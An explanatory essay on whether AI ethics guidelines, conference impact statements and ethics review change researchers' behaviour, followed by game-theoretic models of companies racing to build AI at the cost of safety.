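Fear of restrictions was a motive in 1975. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later admission that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". The US Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in the following years but passed none. The Center for Genetics and Society reposted part of a 2025 essay from *Science* arguing that the 1975 meeting's real legacy is the model of scientists governing themselves, which people now treat as "near-mythic".

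Guidelines written out of self-interest can still be good. The NIH could relax its rules as evidence of safety accumulated, and this would have taken longer if Congress had written them into law. The same flexibility would be a disadvantage if a technology turned out to be more dangerous than expected, because companies that profit from it would have to agree to tighten their own rules.

The charge that supporters of AI guidelines see them as a substitute for regulation fits some supporters better than others. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for binding laws since 2017, including licensing and a ban on superintelligence. In the AAAI survey, about 61% of those who answered the questions on ethics and safety named regulation as an important way to make AI safe, so they evidently don't see guidelines as a substitute.

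Guidelines can also give legislators a starting point, although legislators may not go much further. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) is a resolution that recites all 23 principles but doesn't require companies to do anything.

One way to judge a company's motives is to see how it responds to a proposed law that would impose its own guideline on everybody. A company that really follows a costly guideline should usually welcome a law that makes its rivals bear the same cost. It might honestly object to a badly drafted bill, but if it opposes every version, people have good reason to suspect that the guideline was meant to prevent a law.

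### Who was in the room

The people who write guidelines decide which dangers the guidelines address. Katja Grace, who wrote a detailed history of the 1975 meeting, described the participants as mostly scientists. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended, recalled in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that concern about the dangers prompted the meeting, but the participants were mostly excited about doing the work.

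The meeting concentrated on laboratory accidents. According to Yi, biologists had by then raised other concerns, including military uses, eugenics and experiments on poor people. Ethan Signer, who had taught Mertz at MIT, had asked who would decide how gene manipulation was used and on whom. Critics have since complained that the meeting left out both these questions and the people they affected.

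Ordinary people can deal with technical questions if they have time. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents with no expertise in the subject studied the matter. After several months of hearings, the panel recommended letting the research continue with some safeguards beyond the NIH's, and the council agreed.

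The 2017 conference included more disciplines than the 1975 one, but according to Slate Star Codex, most participants were American or European and realised they had few contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers. This is a serious gap if a norm is to cover the whole field, since the Chinese company Alibaba was among the three largest producers of notable models in 2025. The surveys have a similar gap. O'Donovan and colleagues' questionnaire was only in English, and 8% of those who named a country worked in China.

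Even a representative group could not guarantee that everyone would comply. The philosopher Susan Schneider told Conn (2017), in *Susan Schneider Interview*, that some organisations and governments might not follow the principle of cooperation and transparency, but she still thought it important to set out the guidelines. A written norm at least lets people identify who is breaking it, if it is specific enough to make violations clear.

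Including more people makes it harder to agree on specific guidelines. Suppose 95 of 100 participants support a principle, and the organisers then invite 30 people from countries and occupations they had missed. If 18 of the newcomers support it, total support falls to 113 out of 130, or 87%, which is below the threshold for adoption. The organisers can make the wording vaguer until it passes, or lower the threshold and accept open dissent. They could also publish the vote on every version, including the ones that failed. Companies and legislators would then know how many researchers wanted outside testing and how many wanted companies to test their own models, which they couldn't learn from a single sentence with 95% support.

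## Whether guidelines have changed what researchers do

A guideline can be precise and backed by a large majority and still not change what researchers do. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, treated changing their behavior as a question of social psychology. He thought AI researchers were mostly building more capable systems with little regard for the social effects, and asked what would persuade them to choose differently.

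Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, distinguished extrinsic measures, which impose rules or incentives on researchers whether or not they share the aim, from intrinsic measures, which get researchers to want the aim themselves. A ban on certain designs is an extrinsic measure. Intrinsic measures include cultivating a social norm, asking a respected colleague to make the case, and attaching a stigma to harmful work. Baum thought earlier research had concentrated on extrinsic measures, and that intrinsic ones were at least as important.

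One reason is that people react to rules in different ways. Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their dogs generally work, although the authorities rarely enforce them. But Baum mentioned a common belief that a constitutional amendment against flag burning would lead Americans to burn more flags, because burning one would become a protest against censorship. He did not present this as a finding.

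Anyone on the pavement can see whether a dog owner has complied with the dog law, but compliance with rules about research is usually harder to see. Readers can see that a paper has a paragraph on ethics, but not whether the researchers thought about possible harm before they chose the project. A guideline may therefore change what researchers write about ethics without changing their projects.

| Guideline | What researchers have to do | Who checks | What happens if they don't |
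|---|---|---|---|
| Professional code | Avoid harm, be honest, respect privacy | The professional society, if someone complains | They can lose their membership |
| Impact statement or checklist | Write about the effects of their work | Reviewers and conference staff | The conference can refuse the paper |
| Ethics review | Respond to concerns about their paper | Ethics reviewers and the conference's chairs | The chairs can set conditions or reject the paper |
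| Norm against publishing dangerous results | Withhold or delay details that would help an attacker | Usually nobody outside the laboratory | Colleagues may criticise them |

### Reading a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society for computing, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and revised it in 1992 and 2018. It also wrote the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* with the IEEE Computer Society. The preamble to that code warns that aspirations without details can become "high sounding but empty".

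ACM intends its general code to be a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports a test of whether the code serves that purpose. In the study, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers imagined that they had just become lead developer at a fictional company. About half read a short version of the code, with a link to the full text, and learned that it was central to the company's culture. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose between two actions in each of 11 situations, or said they were unsure. In one situation, a developer who needed to finish some code could take it home on a personal hard drive or stay late at work.

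The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any situation, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less whenever it detected an official test. Judging by the response counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code (43%) were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not (38%).

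The groups were so small that McNamara and colleagues could easily have missed an improvement of 10 percentage points. Their control group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured only what the code adds to a general reminder. A questionnaire also can't measure how well a code gives employees grounds for refusing a manager's request, which is one of its main uses. McNamara and colleagues noted that several studies of codes in other occupations had found fewer unethical decisions, while others had found no effect.

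The experiment is therefore decent evidence that reading a code once has little effect, but weak evidence about the effect of training a profession's members in a code and enforcing it. Computing hardly does either, and only 39 of the 105 professionals said they knew that ACM had a code.

A real case seemed to have more influence than the principles. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But students did not hear about the scandal at random, and those who follow such news may already have been more careful.

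### The NeurIPS impact statements

Conferences have more power over researchers than professional societies do, because researchers need conferences to accept their papers. In 2020 NeurIPS became the first major machine-learning conference to require every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, both good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collects the statements from all 1,898 papers that the conference accepted that year.

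The median statement was 138 words long. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable", which the conference allowed for very theoretical work. The opt-out rate was 25% in theory and 24% in optimisation, but only 2% in applications. This is roughly what one would expect if uses are harder to foresee when proving a theorem than when building a product. Still, three quarters of theory papers did not opt out, though they probably could have.

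The statements tended to be more positive than negative. On average, they used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, although Ashurst and colleagues called this a crude measure. In a survey cited by Ashurst and colleagues, nearly half of the authors had spent less than an hour on their statement. But 16% had sought outside help, and the longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, had more than 4,000 words on topics such as misuse, bias and energy use.

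Authors had little reason to do more. The conference set no standard of quality, and according to *Examining responsibility and deliberation* (2022), it could not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone in 2020. An author who described a serious danger also risked putting off a reviewer. ICML now tries to deal with this problem by telling reviewers, in its 2026 review form, that authors should be rewarded for being open about possible harm to society. The form is reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026).

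NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year, partly because authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility. It replaced the statement with a checklist, on which authors at first reported whether they had discussed any potential negative impacts. They now report whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts, and whether the research conforms to the conference's code of ethics. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, answers yes to both questions, adds a sentence or two of justification, and includes a longer impact statement in an appendix.

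A checklist is easier to complete than an essay, but it may produce the wrong reaction. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025), a review of papers on audio and music, criticized the NeurIPS checklist as long and tedious, and said that such lists lead researchers to think ethics statements are about bureaucracy. This is a mild example of the sort of reaction Baum had in mind.

### What a compulsory section changes

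Newer evidence shows that a conference can quickly change what authors write. Two leading conferences on language technology made a section on limitations compulsory, EMNLP in 2022 and ACL in 2023. Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, studied 16,067 of these sections from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 10% of papers had one while it was voluntary. At EMNLP 2022, 97.8% did, and by EMNLP 2025 every paper did.

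It's hard to attribute a jump like that to anything but the rule. It's less clear whether the sections became more informative. The average number of different limitations per section in ACL papers rose from 1.6 in 2020 to 2.9 in 2025, while the median length stayed at about 140 words. Thaeprasit and colleagues found 90 sections from 2025 that stated no limitation. In these, authors wrote, for example, that extending the work to some other case "remains an area for future exploration", without admitting that they had not tested it. Thaeprasit and colleagues also warned that the spread of large language models at about the same time may explain some of the changes in content.

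Limitations are mostly technical, such as having tested only small models, so they are easier to admit than the possibility that a system could help a government track its critics. The study shows that researchers will add a section when publication depends on it, but it gives no evidence that they chose different projects.

### Ethics review

From 2021, NeurIPS could reject a paper for ethical reasons. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethics reviewers to examine and discuss with the authors. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, report that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or about 3%. The chairs rejected one paper and accepted eight on condition that the authors fixed the problems, which they all did. The retrospective describes the process as "educational, not prohibitive", so these small numbers don't mean that it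 failed to do what it was meant to do.

A bigger problem was that reviewers disagreed about what to flag. That year NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. If they had flagged papers at random, they would have agreed on 0.6 of a paper on average, so their judgments weren't arbitrary. Still, a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other. Bengio and colleagues also had to search for keywords late in the process to find papers that reviewers had missed, on topics such as surveillance.

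Reviewers also flagged many papers by mistake. Of the 419 papers flagged in the main part of the 2022 conference, 103 had no apparent ethical issue, according to *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022).

The most direct evidence on whether ethics review changes research comes from another conference, ICLR, which publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) found 2,498 ICLR submissions with ethics flags from 2022 to 2026. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, and the researchers traced 446 to a later public version. They compared each submission with its later version to see what the authors had done about the concern.

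| What the authors changed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The changes in the last row included removing people's identities from data, getting consent, and adding safety tests. The research itself stayed the same in the other 83% of cases. Authors often promised changes while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those changes after the paper was rejected. Two committees rarely flag the same paper, so authors could reasonably expect that the next conference's committee would not flag theirs.

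The 17% figure may understate how well ethics review works, because authors had no reason to act on mistaken flags. If a quarter of the ICLR flags were mistaken, as at NeurIPS in 2022, and all 76 changes answered genuine concerns, then authors acted on 76 of about 335 genuine concerns, or 23%. Nishi and colleagues also acknowledged that they would miss projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. Their sample leaves out papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have kept their promises.

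It may also be too generous, since authors sometimes change their methods for other reasons. The researchers tried to check this by interviewing authors, but only three of the 25 they invited agreed. One of the three described review as "really about an editorial process". A useful comparison would be how often authors act on technical criticism after a rejection. If they ignore most of that too, the problem is with peer review in general rather than with ethics.

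Timing seems to explain much of this. By the time reviewers see a paper, its authors have collected the data and run the experiments, and a serious objection may require them to start again. The program chairs of NAACL, another language conference, had already concluded in *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) that as much ethics review as possible should happen before submission. Nishi and colleagues suggested a preliminary ethics review while researchers can still change their plans. Stanford University has tried something similar by making some research funding depend on an ethics review. Nishi and colleagues also suggested requiring authors to tell each new conference about earlier flags.

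According to Luccioni and colleagues, the organisers of several internal reviews, including this one and others at Microsoft and DeepMind, cited the NeurIPS process as a reason for starting them. Luccioni and colleagues were assessing a process they ran themselves, but if they are right, the conference had an influence that nobody could detect by comparing two versions of a paper. A review inside a company may also stop a project before there is a paper to flag.

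### Withholding dangerous results

Some results are dangerous because other people can copy them, so researchers have also discussed norms for withholding them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommended independent expert panels to help decide what to publish, stricter requirements for riskier work, and a record of papers rejected because of their risks. Without such a record, outsiders can't count the dangerous results that a norm has kept unpublished.

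The best-known early attempt at restraint was OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a system for generating text, in 2019. The company published a small version in February and held back the largest one, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. In August, two recent graduates released their own copy of the large version. OpenAI released the original in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave others some time to study the risks, but restraint by one laboratory usually works only until someone else does the same work.

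Researchers can also enforce such a norm through public criticism. In 2020, many researchers urged the publisher Springer not to print a paper that claimed to predict whether someone was a criminal from a photograph of their face. Springer replied that it had already rejected the paper after peer review, so the protest may not have changed the outcome. But the protest probably showed other researchers that they could expect criticism if they submitted similar work, which is how Baum thought a stigma would work.

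Secrecy can also do harm. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute pointed out that cryptographers share their systems so that as many people as possible can look for flaws. Security researchers often compromise by telling the owner of a vulnerable system about the flaw before publishing it. The ethics reviewers at NeurIPS in 2021 found that some authors had written about attacks on systems in public use without properly informing the organisations responsible.

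Companies now withhold a lot, including the training code for most notable models of 2025. They would want to keep this information from their competitors anyway, so withholding it isn't good evidence of a safety norm. A better test would be whether they withhold dangerous results that have no commercial value and publish safe results that are commercially valuable.

### What papers are about

Guidelines might also change which topics researchers choose, without anyone objecting to a particular paper. Besides the neglect of societal needs described earlier, Birhane and colleagues found that none of the 100 influential papers they studied mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Their study is a starting point, but it provides little evidence of whether guidelines work, because the latest papers it covers date from 2019, two years after the Asilomar principles and a year before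 the first impact statements.

*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, using word lists to detect ten values, including performance, fairness and benefit to society. Papers in AI subfields such as computer vision still stressed performance, novelty and how widely a method applies. Seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts over the decade, which suggests that authors were claiming more merits in general. Word lists also work best for values stated in standard phrases, and Birhane and colleagues had found that automatic methods missed subtler ones.

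*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) is more useful here. The researchers trained a program to find sentences about ethical values or social problems, from privacy to health care, in about 102,000 papers from 2014 to 2024. They also extracted each paper's main research question, and about 12% of these questions concerned society. The proportion of societal content rose and fell over the decade without a clear trend.

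The kinds of teams writing the societal sentences did change. Teams made up only of computer scientists wrote 49% of them in 2014 and 71% in 2024. The share from teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but nobody from the natural sciences or medicine, fell from 26% to 4%. Those teams still asked a societal question in 35% of their papers, compared with 8% for teams of only computer scientists.

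This implies that if 10% of all sentences were societal in both years and computer scientists working alone always wrote three quarters of the text, the share of societal sentences in their own papers would rise from about 6.5% to 9.5%. One would expect this pattern if computer scientists had absorbed a new norm, and Markus and colleagues suggested the success of impact statements and similar measures as one explanation. They also suggested that researchers may have moved from basic methods to applications because the methods started to work, or that more people trained as computer scientists may now do social science.

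Their data don't show which of these explanations is right. But the overall proportion didn't rise after 2020, as it probably would have if guidelines had shifted the whole field towards society's needs. The measure is also very broad, since it counts a paper on medical scans as societal even if no patient would benefit. The researchers' software failed to extract the abstract from 86% of the papers, so they often had to rely on the introduction or conclusion.

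### Safety research as a share of the field

The growth in AI safety research is much clearer. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onwards. The figures for 2026 don't include NeurIPS.

| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Percentage on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
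| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The share of AI papers that are about safety depends on what counts as safety. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports a Georgetown University estimate of about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022, which is higher than the conference figure for any of those years. Some of the growth may also be relabelling, though that seems unlikely to explain a rise from nine papers to 999. The largest category is interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers, which researchers might have pursued anyway. They now have more reason to mention safety in their abstracts, because the word appeals to reviewers and funders.

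The timing doesn't suggest that guidelines were the main cause. In 2022, seven years after the open letter on beneficial AI and two years after the first impact statements, only 1% of accepted papers were about safety. More than 90% of the safety papers in the table date from 2024 or later, after ChatGPT had made language models famous and given researchers something to test. In 2017, a graduate student could hardly have studied how people trick chatbots into giving dangerous advice.

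### The reply that guidelines work slowly

A supporter of guidelines can answer that they are working, but slowly. The letter of 2015 and the Asilomar principles made safety research respectable, which attracted funding. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015, and that summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. A professor with such a grant could hire students, who might take five years to finish their doctorates and several more to start supervising students themselves. Burden et al. describe how the study of existential risks from AI matured in this way from speculation into an academic discipline.

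When ChatGPT appeared, researchers already had methods and a vocabulary for studying its safety. In 2017, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop one of those methods, training a system on people's judgments of its answers. The method also helped make chatbots good enough to sell, so it is hard to cite as evidence that safety research is purely beneficial.

The reply has a weakness, because almost any later growth would look like a success if the allowed delay were long enough. Public funding is similarly ambiguous evidence. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation and private donors started a $20 million programme for research on safe AI systems, eight years after the first grants but only months after ChatGPT was released.

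Supporters could make the claim testable by saying where the influence should appear. If the early grants mattered, recipients and their students should have written or supervised far more of 2024's safety papers than similar applicants who narrowly missed out. The institute received nearly 300 applications in 2015, so there were plenty of people to compare.

The growth may also have needed both causes. If capable chatbots created the demand for safety research and the earlier grants trained the people who could do it, removing either would have prevented much of the growth, and it would make no sense to ask what percentage was due to each. The increase in safety papers also doesn't show that researchers have become more careful with their other work. In 2025 the three conferences accepted about 15 other papers for every safety paper, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety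 Research Priorities* (2026) still called for investment to help safety research keep pace with capability.

### Separating guidelines from better systems

To separate the effect of a guideline from that of more capable systems, researchers need to compare people who had access to the same systems but worked under different rules. Suppose one conference introduces early ethics review and a similar conference doesn't. Over two years, the proportion of papers that test for misuse rises from 4% to 10% at the first and from 4% to 8% at the second. New models affect both conferences, so the review probably accounts for about 2 of the 6 percentage points gained at the first.

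A rough version of this comparison is already possible. NeurIPS required impact statements before ICLR or ICML did, yet the three conferences have had similar proportions of safety papers. This suggests that the requirement didn't attract much safety research. But many people submit to all three, and if they brought habits from NeurIPS to the other two, the comparison would hide the requirement's effect.

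Random assignment would be better, and conferences have used it before. NeurIPS used it to study how consistent its reviewers were, and ICML used it in 2026 to study the use of language models in peer review. A conference could invite 2,000 teams to register their projects before collecting data, and give 1,000 of them, chosen at random, an early ethics review. If 22% of those teams later changed their data, methods or release plans to address an ethical concern, compared with 17% of the others, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

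Outsiders would have to judge the changes without knowing which teams had received the review. They would also have to track projects that never became papers, since abandoning a harmful project may be the most valuable response. The experiment would not include companies that don't submit their most important work to conferences.

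## How competition rewards speed over safety

Companies that don't present their best work at conferences still have to consider their competitors. To some extent they are in a race, where developers benefit from being first and can move faster by taking less care. Even if all of them want a safe outcome, each may still decide to be careless.

### Two companies and one market

Suppose companies A and B are competing for a market worth 100 units to whichever gets there first. Each can build its AI system carefully or rush. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one rushes, it always wins. A carefully built system is safe, but a rushed one has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that makes the market worthless. The table shows each company's average gain, with A's figure first.

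| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 50, 50 | 0, 70 |
| A rushes | 70, 0 | 35, 35 |

If B takes care, A can expect 70 from rushing and 50 from taking care. If B rushes, A can expect 35 from rushing and nothing from taking care. A does better by rushing in both cases, and so does B. They therefore both rush and expect 35 each, although they could expect 50 each if both took care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

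Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could create a collective action problem for AI companies. Everyone would be better off if all the companies cooperated, but each company expects to gain by not cooperating.

The result depends on the numbers. Suppose a disaster also costs each company 100 units, whoever caused it.

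| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 50, 50 | −30, 40 |
| A rushes | 40, −30 | 5, 5 |

If B takes care, A now does better to take care too, because it gets 50 rather than 40. But if B rushes, A still does better to rush, because it gets 5 rather than −30. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. Mutual care is stable once both companies expect it, and so is mutual rushing.

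*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to the decision whether to build superintelligence at all. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, then building it while the other side holds back has an expected loss once the chance of disaster exceeds 10%. Some company leaders talk as if they were in a stag hunt. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026), though saying so did not commit them to one.

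In a stag hunt, each company's choice depends on how far it trusts the other. If *p* is the chance that B will take care, Askell and colleagues' condition says that A should take care when

50*p* − 30(1 − *p*) > 40*p* + 5(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is more than about 78%. Two companies that both prefer mutual care will therefore both rush if each is only 70% sure of the other.

Askell and colleagues listed five things that make cooperation more likely, each of which matches a term in this inequality: more trust (*p*), a better result from mutual care (50), a smaller loss from being the only careful company (−30), a smaller gain from being the only one to rush (40), and a worse result when both rush (5). For example, if the gain from rushing alone fell from 40 to 20, A would need to be only 54% sure that B would be careful.

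### Racing to the precipice

Real developers can take more or less care, and there are more than two of them. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled *n* teams racing to build the first AI, which they assumed would be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has an ability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

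A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard it would be to build AI. We can find the safety level at which no team gains by changing its own choice as follows:

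1. If every team chooses *s*, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning.
2. One team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, which is the chance that it would otherwise have lost by less than ε.
3. Each extra win is worth *se* to the team, because its own win is worth *s* on average and a rival's is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ.
4. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.
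5. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, and *s* = μ/(*ne*).

If μ/(*ne*) is more than 1, the teams simply choose complete safety. This is the same formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. With μ = 1 it leads to these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
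| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so its carelessness is less likely to matter. With five teams and *e* = 1, each team has an expected utility of 0.04. If they all chose complete safety, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, but its expected utility would be 0.2, five times as much.

A larger μ makes the race safer, because ability then matters more to winning and skimping on safety matters less. Two teams that are bitter enemies choose complete safety if μ is 2. Armstrong and colleagues doubted that anyone could change μ much, since it depends mostly on the technology. They were more hopeful about reducing enmity, by sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, and about persuading teams to merge. Merging would leave more power with fewer people, a drawback that is not included in the model.

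### When rivals know who is ahead

One might expect teams to behave more sensibly if they knew more, but Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of abilities can raise the danger. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams with μ = 1:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
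| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When both teams' abilities are public, the leader has to take just enough risk that its rival would not gain by cutting corners to overtake it. Its safety level is therefore its lead divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.6, but one only 0.1 ahead has to choose 0.1, which makes disaster 90% likely. The average gap between two teams is a third, so the average chance of disaster is two thirds.

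When teams know only their own abilities, the weak ones skimp on safety to compete. A weak team can still win if its rival is weaker.

This finding partly depends on the assumption that the higher score always wins, however small the difference. In reality, a team that is slightly behind might win by luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later article about competing states, drops this assumption. In its model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead gives a large advantage. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but may compete more when they discover they are close. The 2013 result is therefore not a general argument for secrecy.

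### A single winner, and safety that costs speed

Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that there is one winner. Askell and colleagues doubted that coming first is always so valuable, because companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn what customers and regulators want. There may also be no finish line, in which case companies would be racing to stay ahead. Slides by Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *AGI*, similarly describe many competitions, including those over researchers, business customers and military uses.

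In the model, making second place more valuable has the same effect as lowering enmity. If the runner-up gets half as much as the winner, *e* is 0.5, so teams choose complete safety in a two-team race and a safety level of 0.4 in a five-team race. This makes the race less dangerous but doesn't necessarily end it. Companies trying to stay ahead still gain from speed, especially when the gap between them is small. And if several companies have powerful systems, a careless one can cause a disaster without winning.

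The model also assumes that all safety work slows a team down, although some of it, such as training chatbots on people's judgments, makes a product better. Suppose teams could reach a safety level of 0.6 without losing speed, and only further precautions would slow them down. Five teams with *e* = 1 would then choose 0.6 instead of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 40%. The teams would still skip all the precautions that would slow them down.

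### Rivals who meet again

Companies release new systems every few months and can see some of what their rivals are doing. Suppose A and B play the first table's game once for each generation of systems, and a disaster ruins the market for only one generation. Suppose also that each company takes care until the other rushes, and then rushes in every later generation. If A rushes, it gains 20 once and then loses 15 in each later generation. Taking care is the better choice if there is at least a 57% chance that each generation will be followed by another.

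Askell and colleagues therefore thought that one-off games make cooperation look harder than it is. But a company can retaliate only if it notices that its rival has rushed and both are still in business. A disaster that ended the industry would leave nobody to retaliate, and a company with a large enough lead might not care about retaliation.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits, is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, the leader pauses to let safety research catch up, simply because it wants to keep making money. At risk levels in between, either outcome is stable. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms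 can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

The firms in this model benefit from knowing whether a rival has kept its word. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' result, in which teams were often safer not knowing how able their rivals were. But knowing what a rival has decided can also cause trouble. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh considered firms that can stop only once and suspect that their rival may never stop. If the firms trust each other very little, they race until disaster. With moderate trust, somewhat faster news of a rival's decision can make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait and see the other stop, but very fast news solves this problem.

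*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in repeated races. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised that player's own risk of a setback after winning or drawing.

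The researchers had predicted that participants would make fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that attitudes to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants were, however, more likely to make an unsafe choice just after their opponent had made one. Those who had fallen behind also seemed to take more risks, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Both patterns need retesting because the researchers looked for them only after their predictions had failed. The participants also bore the risks of their own choices, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everybody.

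### Customers, courts and regulators

Drug companies can also gain by reaching the market first, but they don't usually race to sell drugs with the least possible testing. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that customers, courts and regulators make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

In the first table, A gains 20 by rushing when B takes care. If a court would make A pay damages for any disaster it caused, and the chance of disaster is 30%, damages of more than about 67 would outweigh that gain. But if A can pay at most 50 before going bankrupt, its expected payment is only 15, and it still gains 5 by rushing. Liability law therefore does least to deter companies from risking the largest disasters.

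Customers put useful pressure on companies too. A programming assistant that deletes people's files will probably lose many of its users within weeks. But customers can't inspect a large neural network for rare faults. They also have less reason to pay for other people's safety than for their own. Askell and colleagues gave the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the person who bought it.

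Companies may not know how dangerous a system is, and regulators usually know less. Markets therefore seem likely to make AI systems reliable in everyday use, where failures are frequent and easy to see. Markets give much less protection against a disaster that has never happened.

### What newer models add

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they found that more competitors make disaster more likely. In their model, if the market is large enough, firms race even when they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, quotes Dziuda as saying that firms do this "because other firms are racing."

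In the second table, if the chance of disaster from a rushed system rises from 30% to 40%, each company can expect −10 when both rush, so both would be better off if the market didn't exist. But a company that takes care while its rival rushes can expect −40, so rushing is still the better choice. A chief executive can therefore sincerely call AI dangerous, ask for regulation that binds everyone, and keep building AI.

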